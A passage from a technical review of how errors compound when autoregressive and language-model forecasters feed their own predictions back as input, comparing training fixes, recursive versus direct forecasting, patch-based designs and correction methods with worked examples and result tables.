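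| iFlowformer | 0.263 / 0.255 | 0.475 / 0.572 | 0.333 / 0.363 |
| iFlashformer | 0.257 / 0.251 | 0.448 / 0.524 | 0.333 / 0.359 |

The rollout has the lower error in eight of the twelve comparisons, even though it covers 768 values instead of 720. Its error is higher than that of iTransformer, the best of the four models under ordinary training, on two of the three datasets. Models trained with AROpt to predict all 720 values at once had even lower error, so the method reduces but does not eliminate the error added by feeding predictions back into the model.

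Other results suggest that less feedback error is only part of the explanation. AROpt cut iInformer's error on the first 96 electricity values from 0.190 to 0.131, although the model predicts those values from a true history, so compounding cannot have affected them. Differences in training could account for some of the gap, because Li and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training from an earlier paper and did not retrain those models. Their ablation is a fairer test because it rolls out the same small model with and without AROpt, and the version with AROpt did better. Results were less consistent outside this family of forecasters. For example, the first-block error of Flowformer, an older design, rose from 0.182 to 0.505 on the weather data.

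The premise that error should rise from block to block is doubtful. Li and colleagues say it describes the rollout process, not the series, and call it a coarse tendency with local exceptions. But they measure error against the actual series, so error also depends on how hard each block is to predict. The weather data have a value every ten minutes, so a block of 96 covers 16 hours, and successive blocks fall at different times of day. If nights are easier to predict than afternoons, a good forecaster's error should sometimes fall from one block to the next. In a contracting series, error levels off, and a later block will then have lower error than an earlier one about half the time by chance. AROpt treats each of these cases as a sign of inconsistency and trains less on that block. This does little harm with β = 0.1, but it's a reason not to raise β. Li and colleagues list strongly mean-reverting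 and highly chaotic series as untested.

### Rewards for whole forecasts

A language model's forecast passes through a choice of discrete tokens, so training cannot adjust the model through the rollout as AROpt does. Reinforcement learning gets round this. The model writes a complete output y, a program gives it a reward R, and training changes the parameters in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ log Q(y),

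where b is a baseline, often the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. Outputs that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so. Every history in this procedure comes from the model itself.

Ranzato and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2016. A model learns very little from rewards for random text, so they started with one already trained by teacher forcing. At first, they applied the reward only to the last few tokens of each output and kept the ordinary loss for the rest. They then gradually switched earlier tokens from the ordinary loss to the reward.

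For a forecast, the reward can be the negative squared error, computed after converting the text to numbers. Suppose the museum's next two values are 80 and 85, and the model samples four forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 83, 88 | 18 | −1.75 |
| 80, 86 | 1 | +15.25 |
| 83, 91 | 45 | −28.75 |
| 81, 85 | 1 | +15.25 |

Training makes the second and fourth forecasts more likely. It also makes 88 slightly less likely after 83, although 88 is the best continuation of that history, because a single reward covers the whole forecast and cannot show which number lowered it. The problem gets worse as forecasts get longer. For a forecast with 384 tokens, it takes many samples to determine which tokens affected the reward.

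Yucong Luo and colleagues used this approach in *Time Series Forecasting as Reasoning* (2025) to train Time-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it gives a forecast. They first trained it on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined several measures of forecast quality. They reported better forecasts on a range of datasets. This does not establish that the model copes better with its own mistakes, since it could simply make fewer of them. The experiments with planted errors described earlier gave mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning helps models cope with mistakes.

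The reward also affects which forecasts the model learns to write. If demand in the next hour is equally likely to be 60 or 100, a model that samples the two values correctly has an average squared error of 800. A model that always writes 80 has an error of 400 and gets the higher reward, although demand is never 80. Reinforcement learning on squared error therefore teaches a model to write averages, and the spread of its samples no longer indicates the uncertainty. Scoring a group of samples together can prevent this. One standard score takes the average distance between the samples and the true value and subtracts half the average distance between pairs of samples. Lower scores are better. The correct mixture of 60 and 100 scores 10, while a constant 80 scores 20.

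### Learning from a teacher's corrections

On-policy distillation replaces the single reward with a correction at every token. A student model writes an output, and a stronger teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that output. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues tested it in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024) on summarization, translation and arithmetic word problems, but not on forecasting.

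The method avoids the labelling problem because the teacher's predictions are conditioned on what the student wrote. If the student's coin shows tails, the teacher predicts tails. The method also comes close to an objective that Huszár considered ideal for generating realistic output but impractical, the divergence KL(Q‖P), which is averaged over the model's own samples rather than the data. By the chain rule, it equals the sum of the per-token divergences on histories the model generated. Computing it requires the true probability of any sequence the model might write, which a teacher can estimate but a finite dataset cannot provide.

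For a forecaster, this gives a different training target from Data as Demonstrator. After the mistaken 83, a teacher that sees only the numbers would probably recommend 88, the normal continuation, rather than the recorded 85. The student would learn to predict as well from its own histories as from real ones, which removes exposure bias in the strict sense. But the error of 3 would carry forward, because the teacher's input doesn't show that 83 was a mistake.

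The student also inherits the teacher's weaknesses. The teacher has probably seen few badly distorted series too, so its predictions may be poor where correction matters most, as with the oracle that Arora and colleagues used. For simulated systems, the exact rule could serve as the teacher.

### Number-aware losses

Cross-entropy does not distinguish a near miss from a large error. In *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025) address this with Numerical Token Integrity Loss. Its token-level part extends the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Its sequence-level part penalises the overall difference between the predicted and actual numbers. The paper reports that the loss significantly improves numerical prediction in language models, including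 models that also take images.

When there is one true digit, the earth mover's distance is the average distance between the predicted digit and the true one. It therefore distinguishes the two models in the earlier example that had the same cross-entropy. The distance is 0.4 for the model that split its probability between 5 and 6, and 1.6 for the one that split it between 5 and 9.

Scoring each digit separately can rank forecasts wrongly, because a number's size depends on all its digits together. If the true value is 800, the digits of a forecast of 799 are off by 1, 9 and 9, a total of 19, while the digits of a forecast of 700 are off by a total of only 1. Comparing the complete numbers gives errors of 1 and 100, which correctly ranks 799 as the better forecast.

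Even that comparison can fail if the digits come from teacher forcing. Suppose the true number is 800, and one model writes either 800 or 799 with equal probability, while another writes either 800 or 700. Under teacher forcing, both models predict the second digit after the true 8, even if they would have written 7, and both correctly give 0. Their probabilities are identical at every position, so any loss calculated from those probabilities is the same for both models. The difference appears only when the models generate the whole number themselves, because the first is then off by at most 1 and the second is off by 100 half the time.

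The true distribution does not minimise the plain earth mover's distance, which is the same fault that Huszár found in scheduled sampling. If the next digit is 3, 5 or 9 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, a model that reports exactly these probabilities has an average distance of 2.52. A model that always predicts 5, the median, has a lower average of 1.8. Adding cross-entropy to the loss brings the model's predictions closer to the right spread, but the true distribution still does not minimise the combined loss.

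Number-aware losses can reduce the error of each prediction, but the model still sees the same histories in training, so the mismatch remains. These losses reduce the fresh error ξ in the error recursion but do not target the sensitivity A. Halving ξ halves the error at every horizon as long as the recursion holds, but if A is 1.05, the error doubles again in about 14 steps.

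## Predicting many values in one step

A forecasting model that predicts several values at once makes fewer predictions from its own earlier output, so its errors have fewer chances to compound. Forecasting 720 hourly values (30 days) one at a time takes 720 predictions, and all but the first have the model's own output in their input. Forecasting them in patches of 48 takes 15 predictions, 14 of which have earlier output in their input. A model that outputs all 720 values together makes one prediction from true values only, so its errors cannot feed back into its input.

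Making fewer predictions does not by itself reduce error. If A is 1.05 in the error recursion, an hourly model enlarges an old error 10.4-fold over 48 steps, and a patch model that has learned the same dynamics enlarges it by the same factor in a single step. The advantage of patches therefore has to come from training. A patch model's loss includes errors up to 48 hours ahead, so training can reduce them directly, whereas teacher forcing on single values measures only the error one hour ahead.

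### Recursive and direct forecasting

Statisticians faced this choice decades before language models existed. Recursive forecasting fits a one-step model and applies it repeatedly. Direct forecasting, in its original form, fits a separate model for each number of steps ahead. It does better when the one-step model is misspecified.

Suppose a measured quantity has a slow component, which keeps 90% of its distance from the average at each step, plus independent measurement noise of the same variance. The model's only input is the latest measurement. On average, half of any deviation in that measurement is noise, so the best one-step prediction keeps half of 90%, or 45%, of the deviation. A recursive model applies this rule six times to predict six steps ahead, which leaves 0.8% of the deviation. The true expected deviation after six steps is half of 0.9⁶, or 27%, of the original. A direct model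 fitted to values six steps apart learns that figure, and its mean squared error is about 7% lower than the recursive model's. The recursive model does worse because it corrects for measurement noise at every step, although its own predictions don't contain any.

A recursive model can produce the best two-step forecast in this example. That forecast keeps 40.5% of the deviation, so the model would have to keep 64% at each step, but one-step training selects 45% instead. *Epistemic Error Decomposition* proves more generally that, for linear models with two past values, some one-step rule applied twice always reproduces the best direct two-step forecast. Training on whole rollouts, as AROpt does, is one way to search for such a rule. Giving the model more past values would also help in the example, because averaging several measurements removes much of the noise.

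*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested both strategies on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. The models were linear, and each forecast used only data from before its starting date. The table gives the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the recursive one, averaged over the series, so figures above 1 favour recursion.

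| Series | Past values used | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135 series) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135 series) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts did clearly better only for prices, wages and money, and only when the models used few past values. Marcellino and colleagues suggest that the best predictor for these series depends on values from further back than the last four. The advantage disappears when the models use 12 past values, as it would in the measurement example.

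For the other series, recursion did better, and its lead grew with the horizon, the opposite of what one would expect if compounding error dominated. Marcellino and colleagues favour the explanation that direct models estimate their parameters less precisely, and that this adds more error than the bias they avoid. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* reaches a similar conclusion from theory and simulations, which favour recursion for small samples and long horizons. Imprecise estimates should matter less, though, for networks trained on billions of values than for linear models fitted to a few hundred monthly ones.

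### Nonlinear series and joint outputs

When a series is nonlinear, feeding the average prediction back into the model biases later forecasts, even if the one-step model is perfect. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, show that the second-step forecast omits a term of about ½σ²f″, where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks and f″ is the curvature of the true rule. For the logistic map, f″ is −8, so when σ is 0.05 the two-step forecast is 0.01 too high. Sampling avoids this bias because each sampled path contains its own shock, so the average over many paths accounts for the curvature.

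Ben Taieb and Atiya also ran simulations with nearest-neighbour methods and small neural networks on series of 50 to 400 values. Recursive forecasts generally varied most from one training set to another, although they did well when the network could represent the true process exactly. Direct forecasts improved relative to the others as the series got longer. But because each step had its own model, consecutive direct forecasts could be unrelated and jump in ways the real series would not.

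A single network that outputs every step together shares its parameters between steps, which reduces variance. But errors are usually largest at distant steps, so these dominate the training loss and forecasts for the first few steps become less accurate. Ben Taieb and Atiya recommend a compromise in which each model trains on a few neighbouring steps. An earlier paper, *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011), compared strategies on 111 series from a forecasting competition and also found that those with several outputs performed best.

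Other methods combine recursive and direct forecasting. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2022), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, start with recursive forecasts and train direct models to correct them. For the museum forecaster that adds 40 visitors a week instead of 50, the correction model for week 20 would learn to add the missing 200 visitors. Green (2024) searched a larger set of such combinations on 18 datasets, forecasting 10 to 80 steps ahead, and reports that new combinations consistently beat the existing strategies.

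Recursive forecasting can be more flexible than direct forecasting, because applying a nonlinear rule twice gives a more complicated rule than applying it once. In a test with very small networks on electricity-transformer readings, *Epistemic Error Decomposition* found that recursive two-step forecasts had lower error on average than direct ones but varied more between runs. In *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, Ben Taieb concludes that choosing between the two methods requires testing.

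### The whole horizon from a language model

Time-LLM is a direct forecaster that uses a language model. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Time Series*, it represents the series with "text prototypes" that LLaMA-7B can process, and adds a written prompt with instructions and background knowledge.

Time-LLM's final linear layer outputs the whole forecast at once, so the model doesn't take its own predictions as input, but the forecast length is fixed. A layer with 96 outputs cannot produce 720 values without training a new layer or feeding the forecast back in. In *Closing the Loop*, Zhang and colleagues object that the design also turns a generative model into a regressor. Time-LLM outputs one number for each time step, so users can no longer sample different continuations.

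An unmodified language model can also forecast directly. LLM Processes can use a separate prompt for the value at each future time, with only true observations in the prompt. A 720-value forecast then takes 720 independent queries, which can run in parallel, and the model still generates values and gives a full distribution for each one. But independent queries don't capture how the values depend on one another, and they scored worse than conditioned predictions in the tests by Requeima and colleagues described earlier.

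Forecasting each value separately loses the relationships between values, which matter whenever a decision depends on several of them together. Suppose electricity demand in each of two hours is equally likely to be 60 or 100. The chance that both hours reach 100 is 50% if they always move together and 25% if they are independent. The separate forecasts are identical in both cases, so a grid operator cannot use them to work out that chance. A rollout that samples the second hour given the first can represent the difference.

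### One patch after another

AutoTimes predicts the next patch, much as a language model predicts the next token. It can continue for as many patches as the user wants, but it has to take its own output as input. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for LLM-based Time Series Forecasting* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists results for AutoTimes and Time-LLM on seven standard datasets. AutoTimes had the lower average squared error on five and the same error on one.

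The results by horizon don't show a consistent penalty for feedback. On hourly readings from electricity transformers, AutoTimes and Time-LLM had almost equal errors at 96 steps (0.360 and 0.362), but AutoTimes had a much lower error at 720 (0.406 against 0.442). On electricity consumption, AutoTimes had a slightly lower error at 96 steps (0.129 against 0.131) and a slightly higher one at 720 (0.199 against 0.192). The models differ in more than their output, so these figures can't measure the effect of feedback. They show, however, that a rollout in patches can be about as accurate as direct prediction over a month of hourly data.

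TimesFM, which Google trained on time series rather than text, has longer output patches than input patches. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with input patches of 32 values and output patches of 128. During training, the model predicts values 33 to 160 from the first 32, values 65 to 192 from the first 64, and so on. It then needs two predictions to forecast 256 values, instead of the eight it would need with output patches of 32. For 720 values, it needs six instead of 23.

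Das and colleagues call this a middle ground. Earlier work had found that predicting the full horizon at once was more accurate, but a general-purpose forecaster doesn't know the horizon in advance. When Das and colleagues predicted 512 steps of the transformer data, the average error fell steadily as they lengthened the output patch from 8 to 128 values. But many monthly and yearly training series are too short to fill very long output patches. According to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), long output patches remain a distinctive feature of TimesFM-2.5.

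Some mismatch between training and use remains even with two predictions. For the second, TimesFM's input ends with four patches that it generated itself, although training supplied only real ones. The original version was also trained on squared error, which favours averages. These are smoother than any real series, so the second prediction continues from an unusually smooth history. The model also outputs a single path, with no sampled alternatives.

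### Which patch size works best

A controlled experiment by Yehya, Pantea and colleagues, *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026), offers better evidence on chain length than comparisons between published models. They trained two kinds of transformer forecaster, a decoder and an encoder, on the same mixture of time series, not on text. The decoder predicts one patch at a time and feeds each prediction back as input. The encoder receives the history followed by blank patches for the future, and fills in all the blanks in one pass. The researchers tested both on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark.

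With a history of 2,048 values, the encoder did best with patches of eight values, the smallest size tested. This size gave the lowest absolute error of the four on 57 of the 97 tasks. The decoder did best overall with patches of 64, but the best size varied with the forecast horizon. Patches of 16 most often had the lowest absolute error on short tasks, and patches of 128 did best on medium and long ones.

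Compounding error would produce this pattern. Small patches preserve detail, which helps both models, but they also lengthen the decoder's rollout. A 720-value forecast takes 45 predictions in patches of 16 and six in patches of 128. The encoder has no rollout, so small patches give it more detail without compounding its errors.

Other explanations are possible. Yehya and colleagues changed the sizes of the decoder's input and output patches together, so a larger patch also trained the model to predict further ahead and represented the history more coarsely. The encoders and decoders differed in size, normalisation and output layer too. The best encoder was more accurate than the best decoder, but the decoder took only about an eighth as much compute to train.

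### Chronos from samples to quantiles

The original Chronos sampled one value at a time, so a 720-value path took 720 predictions and a set of 20 paths took 14,400. But this made each path a joint sample, so forecasters could use the paths to answer questions about totals, peaks or consecutive hours.

The successors to Chronos predict many future values at once instead of one at a time. Chronos-Bolt, which Amazon released in November 2024, takes the history in patches and outputs quantiles, such as the value that demand has a 90% chance of staying below, instead of sampled paths. Amazon reported 5% lower error than the original models of the same size and forecasts up to 250 times as fast. Most of the speedup must come from using far fewer prediction steps. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute, because Chronos-Bolt also changed the input and the training loss.

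Yehya and colleagues describe Chronos-2 as an encoder that predicts all the masked future patches in parallel, like the encoder in their own experiment. It therefore doesn't feed predicted patches back in as input within a forecast. But quantiles for separate hours, like separate queries to a language model, don't specify how the hours move together. The 90% quantiles for 24 hours don't form a 90% upper limit for the whole day, because the chance that demand exceeds at least one of them is usually well above 10%.

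### From a coarse shape to a detailed forecast

SCALER, the method that Le and colleagues propose, shortens the chain by changing its direction. Most rollouts go from early values to late ones. SCALER goes from a rough version of the whole forecast to a detailed one:

1. A small transformer predicts the coarse shape of the entire horizon. For a 96-value forecast, this has 12 points.
2. A pretrained language model, LLaMA-7B by default, refines the shape at resolutions of up to 96 points. Its input at each stage is the encoded history and all the coarser versions so far.
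3. A decoder turns the result into the final forecast.

SCALER uses the same number of refinement stages however long the forecast is. An error in the first hour is not carried forward hour by hour to the last, though an error in the coarse shape can affect every hour. During training, the later stages receive the model's own coarse predictions instead of the true coarse shapes, which avoids much of the mismatch that teacher forcing would create between stages.

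SCALER had the lowest average squared error, or tied for it, on six of the seven datasets. To test the coarse forecast, Le and colleagues removed it, so the language model used only the history. The table gives the squared error in each case.

| Data | 96 steps, without coarse shape | 96 steps, with | 720 steps, without | 720 steps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings | 0.367 | 0.345 | 0.434 | 0.399 |
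| Electricity consumption | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.223 | 0.194 |
| Weather | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.329 | 0.306 |
| Traffic | 0.362 | 0.334 | 0.423 | 0.399 |

The coarse shape reduced error in every case, but the percentage reduction was smaller at 720 steps than at 96 on three of the four datasets. It grew with length only on the transformer readings. If the coarse shape helped mainly by preventing drift over long horizons, its benefit should have grown with length on the other datasets too.

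Le and colleagues also extended the horizon on the transformer data to 2,160 steps and found that SCALER's lead over Time-LLM and over TimeReasoner, a method based on a reasoning language model, widened from 720 steps onwards. They suggest that methods without a coarse shape accumulate mismatches. Accumulated mismatches can't fully explain Time-LLM's results, because it has no rollout.

The language model's contribution seems modest. Replacing LLaMA-7B with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.379 on the transformer data and from 0.154 to 0.159 on electricity. SCALER uses the language model to refine vectors rather than write numbers. Because it is trained on squared error, it produces a single forecast rather than joint samples. SCALER is about seven times as fast as TimeReasoner.

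### The designs in current use

Yehya and colleagues list strong models of several designs on the current benchmarks GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. PatchTST-FM and Chronos-2 fill in future patches in parallel, while TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 and Toto generate one or more patches at a time. The TiRex family uses recurrent networks, and FlowState is a state-space model. Because these models also differ in training data, size and loss, we can't tell from their rankings how much a shorter chain of predictions helps. None of the transformers on the list samples one value at a time as the original Chronos did.

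However, the two general language models that led the WhatIf-Bench tests wrote every value as text. A model can evidently still forecast accurately over a long chain of tokens when it can work out the course of the series before it writes the first value.

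## Correcting predictions while they are generated

Retraining a large model is expensive, and many developers do not release their models' weights. Users can still adjust the predictions by estimating and removing errors during a rollout, correcting the finished forecast, or combining several forecasts. They can also supply new data or have a program do the arithmetic, both of which change the problem the model has to solve.

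### A corrector inside the rollout

Zhang and colleagues built F-LLM to correct a language model's forecast before each prediction returns as input. The language model, LLaMA-2-7B, is frozen, so its weights do not change. Training adjusts only an input layer, an output layer and a small network called the residual estimator. A residual is the value in the history minus the model's prediction of it. F-LLM produces each patch of the forecast as follows:

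1. The model reads a window of recent patches and predicts what follows each one. Its last prediction is the raw forecast of the next patch.
2. The other predictions are for patches already in the window. F-LLM subtracts them from those patches, which gives a series of residuals.
3. The residual estimator uses this series to estimate the next residual.
4. F-LLM adds the estimate to the raw forecast, appends the corrected patch to the window and repeats the process.

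The museum forecaster adds 40 visitors a week when the true growth is 50. On the history 600, 650, 700, 750, it predicts 640, 690 and 740 for the last three counts, so every residual is 10. An estimator that has learned to predict another residual of 10 removes this kind of steady bias by raising the next forecast from 790 to 800, and the one after that from 840 to 850.

But F-LLM gets no new observations while it forecasts, whereas a thermostat measures the room again after each adjustment. Once 800 is in the window, its residual is 800 − 790 = 10, which is just the correction that F-LLM added. Zhang and colleagues use a history of 672 hours, and patches of about 48 hours worked best in their tests. At that size, a 720-hour forecast has 15 patches, and by the last one all 14 patches in the window are the model's own predictions. The estimator treats its earlier corrections as if they were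 measured errors. Because it learned from real residuals, it has a form of exposure bias itself.

F-LLM also requires a language model that lets it pass in its own vectors and read vectors out, even though the model's weights stay frozen. A model that accepts only text does not allow this.

### When feedback stabilises the error

The theory behind F-LLM considers an ideal corrector that knows the current error exactly and subtracts it from the next prediction. The error recursion becomes

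Δ(t+1) = A·Δ(t) − Δ(t) + ξ(t) = (A − 1)·Δ(t) + ξ(t).

With several variables, A is a matrix and the identity matrix I replaces the 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that if ‖A − I‖ is at most q < 1 and the new error is at most γ at every step, the total error eventually stays within γ/(1 − q). If the corrector's estimate of the error is off by up to η, the bound becomes (γ + η)/(1 − q).

This condition keeps the error bounded, but it does not guarantee that correction helps. The table gives the calculated long-run error as a multiple of the fresh error, first for fresh errors with random signs and then for a constant bias.

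| A | A − 1 | Random, uncorrected | Random, corrected | Constant bias, uncorrected | Constant bias, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | grows without limit | 1.0 | grows without limit | 1.1 |

Feedback works very well when A is near 1. When A is 0.1, an isolated error of 10 would shrink to 1 and then to 0.1 without correction. The correction arrives after most of the error has gone, so the error becomes −9, then 8.1, then −7.3. The condition still holds, since 0.9 is below 1, but random errors end up more than twice as large as they would without feedback. For random errors, the break-even point is A = 0.5. Above A = 2, the corrected forecast becomes unstable.

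The trained estimator doesn't follow this rule. It estimates the error of the patch the model has just predicted, whereas the ideal corrector subtracts the error of the previous patch. If that estimate were perfect, the forecast would be perfect whatever the value of A. The estimator is trained to predict a one-step residual, so it probably removes the predictable part of ξ and leaves A unchanged. Zhang and colleagues call the condition a design principle, not a guarantee for the full system.

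They try to limit A separately. While training the input and output layers on true histories, they slightly disturb the vector that enters the output layer and penalise the layer if its output changes too much. They then freeze both layers before training the estimator, so that its target stays fixed. The penalty affects only part of A, because an earlier error also passes through the input layer and the language model before it reaches the next prediction.

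### What F-LLM's results show

The next table gives mean squared errors for hourly readings from an electricity transformer (the ETTh1 dataset), for electricity consumption and for weather. LoRA is a common way to adapt a language model by training small additions to its weights.

| Data | Steps | Frozen model | With LoRA | F-LLM | F-LLM's gain over the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.362 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 4.1% |
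| Transformer | 720 | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.395 | 5.3% |
| Electricity | 96 | 0.142 | 0.131 | 0.117 | 17.6% |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.218 | 0.207 | 0.186 | 14.7% |
| Weather | 96 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.140 | 4.8% |
| Weather | 720 | 0.320 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 4.7% |

F-LLM has the lowest error in every row, but the relative gain is about the same at 96 steps as at 720. A 96-step forecast is two patches long if each patch has 48 values, and one patch long if each has 96, so there is little or no feedback to correct. Most of the gain at that length probably comes from removing a regular bias in predictions made from true data. The results are therefore weak evidence that F-LLM corrects accumulated error. They don't rule it out, because the absolute gains are somewhat larger at 720 steps, and the unpredictable part of the error also grows with the horizon, which lowers the percentage gain.

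A more direct test compared F-LLM with a version that applies its corrections only after the rollout. Zhang and colleagues report that this version did worse at every horizon, which favours correcting during generation. A version without the smoothness penalty also did worse at every horizon. The language model also contributes to accuracy. When they replaced it with a small network and kept the corrector, the error on the transformer readings was 0.377 at 96 steps and 0.438 at 720, worse than the language model without any correction.

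### Repairing the forecast afterwards

*Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) corrects the rollout after it is finished. The paper tests purpose-built neural forecasters, not language models. In its first experiment, TimeMixer used 96 hourly readings from an electrical transformer to predict the next 96, and repeated this for horizons of up to 720 hours. Its error was up to 28.8% higher when it was given its own predictions as input than when it was given the true values before each new block. Part of that increase arises because the true values reflect recent shocks that the predictions miss.

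Recursive forecasts nevertheless matched or beat those of models trained to output the whole horizon at once in 7 of 12 comparisons, which covered two forecasters, three datasets and two error measures. On the electrical transformer readings, recursive forecasts had lower error in all four comparisons. On road traffic, recursion lowered the squared error of TimesNet from 0.761 to 0.701 but raised TimeMixer's from 0.504 to 0.549. Feeding predictions back can add a good deal of error, but still less than learning to predict a distant horizon directly.

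The corrector, UEC-STD, is a small network trained on the forecaster's own rollouts. These rollouts come from a part of the data that the forecaster did not train on, because its errors on familiar data would be unrealistically small. For each block, the corrector reads the preceding 96 values and the forecast. It splits the forecast into a moving average, which represents the trend, and a remainder, which represents the seasonal pattern, and estimates a correction for each. The final forecast is

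corrected value = forecast + β × (trend correction + seasonal correction).

The strength β lies between 0 and 1, and a further test on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data selects it. On the seven standard datasets, the selected β for squared error never exceeded 0.5 and was most often 0.1, which applies only a tenth of the estimated correction. These low values suggest that the estimates were noisy.

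Since the corrected values never go back into the forecaster, UEC-STD cannot stop one error from causing another. It can only learn what a rollout typically looks like once errors have built up, and subtract the regular part. Averaged over several forecasters, the gains were:

| Data | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Seven standard datasets (average) | 2.32% | 0.94% |
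| US births | 20.98% | 13.35% |
| Flow of the Saugeen River | 5.55% | 12.32% |
| Sunspots | 3.62% | 1.74% |

The error reductions on the last three datasets average 10.05% and 9.13%, but US births account for most of the reduction in squared error. Other designs carried a greater risk of increasing the error. For example, a corrector using decision trees (XGBoost) cut the squared error by 9.5% on transformer readings taken every 15 minutes but doubled it on US births. UEC-STD sometimes increased the error too, raising iTransformer's from 0.398 to 0.414 on the 15-minute readings.

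Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the corrector helps only because it sees extra data. They retrained two forecasters with that data included, and correction still improved the forecasters' traffic predictions. Most of their results come from single runs, but they repeated one comparison three times. Correction lowered TimeMixer's average squared error on the hourly transformer readings from 0.436 to 0.427. This 1.9% drop is larger than the variation between runs.

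The pattern of gains across horizons fits error accumulation better than F-LLM's does. With a simpler corrector on the 15-minute readings, the gain grew with the horizon, and correction made the forecast worse at 96 steps, where TimeMixer makes a single prediction from true data. On the hourly readings, the gain peaked at 336 steps. But a gain of about 2% is small compared with the error added by feeding predictions back in, which is up to 28.8%. Much of that added error comes from lacking information about the future, which no corrector has.

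### Choosing the steps of the rollout

Some frozen forecasters can predict blocks of different lengths, so the user can choose how often the model takes its own output as input. Chronos-2, which predicts in patches of 16 values, can produce a four-patch forecast on eight schedules: all four patches at once, one at a time, one and then three, and so on. In *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, Kim, Lee and Song (2026) trained small networks to pick a schedule for each series from Chronos-2's internal activations. Five of these networks vote, and if they disagree, the system predicts all the patches at once.

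The number of schedules doubles with every extra patch and reaches 1,024 for 11 patches. To keep the search manageable, Kim and colleagues build the forecast from short lengths to long ones and keep only the best version of each length, which requires evaluating 66 candidates for 11 patches. On tasks of 2 to 11 patches, with candidates scored against the true future, this method achieved 96.7% of the improvement that an exhaustive search found.

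In actual use, when the future is unknown, the selectors improved accuracy over a single prediction by only 0.20% on the whole benchmark and 0.68% on the 19 tasks with the longest horizons. Choosing with knowledge of the true future would have improved it by 3.25% and 9.13%. Those larger figures exaggerate what is achievable, because one of several equally good forecasts will always land closest by luck, and the history doesn't predict which. Still, the result shows that a forecaster sometimes does better when it is given its own predictions. No fixed schedule that Kim and colleagues tried beat predicting everything at once, so any benefit depends on the particular series.

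### One path or many

The user of a language model that writes digits also has to decide how to turn its probabilities into a forecast. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable digit at each step, doesn't always find the most probable number. Suppose the model gives 80 a probability of 40% and each number from 70 to 79 a probability of 6%. The first digit is 7 with a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding writes 7 first and produces a number with a probability of only 6%.

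The most probable number isn't necessarily the best forecast either. In this example the median is 78, which minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean is 76.7, which minimises the expected squared error. The most probable value, 80, is best only if the score counts exact matches. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument about text. The user can calculate the mean or the median from a set of sampled paths.

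Averaging several sampled paths reduces the randomness that sampling adds. If a series wanders randomly and the model is perfect, a single sampled path has 1.41 times the typical error of the best possible forecast. The mean of 20 paths has 1.02 times that error, and the mean of 128 has 1.004 times. Adding paths beyond a few dozen barely reduces the error of the mean.

Averaging the paths cannot remove an error that they share. If the museum model adds too few visitors every week, the mean of its paths will be too low no matter how many are averaged. Averaging also cannot remove the error that comes from the unpredictable part of the real series.

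Taking the median, as LLMTime does, also protects against a few paths that go badly wrong. If 18 paths predict 80 and two predict 800, the mean is 152 but the median is still 80. This protection weakens as the horizon grows. If each path has a 1% chance per step of diverging upwards permanently, more than half are expected to have diverged after 69 steps, and the median will then be too high as well.

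Sampled paths help in judging uncertainty only if the model's probabilities are sound. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-4 represented uncertainty worse than GPT-3, and that the chat versions of LLaMA-2 forecast much worse than the originals. They attribute this to GPT-4's handling of digits and probably also to training models to follow human preferences.

Experiments have found different temperatures to be best. In *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasters that reason in text, error on solar-power data was lowest at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025), which introduced TimeReasoner, found that squared error fell as the temperature rose to 0.6, then increased at higher temperatures. The TFRBench test counted only forecasts that had met an accuracy threshold, so it leaves out failures that a change of temperature might cause or prevent.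 In both systems, temperature also affects the reasoning before the forecast, not just the digits, so neither result isolates compounding error.

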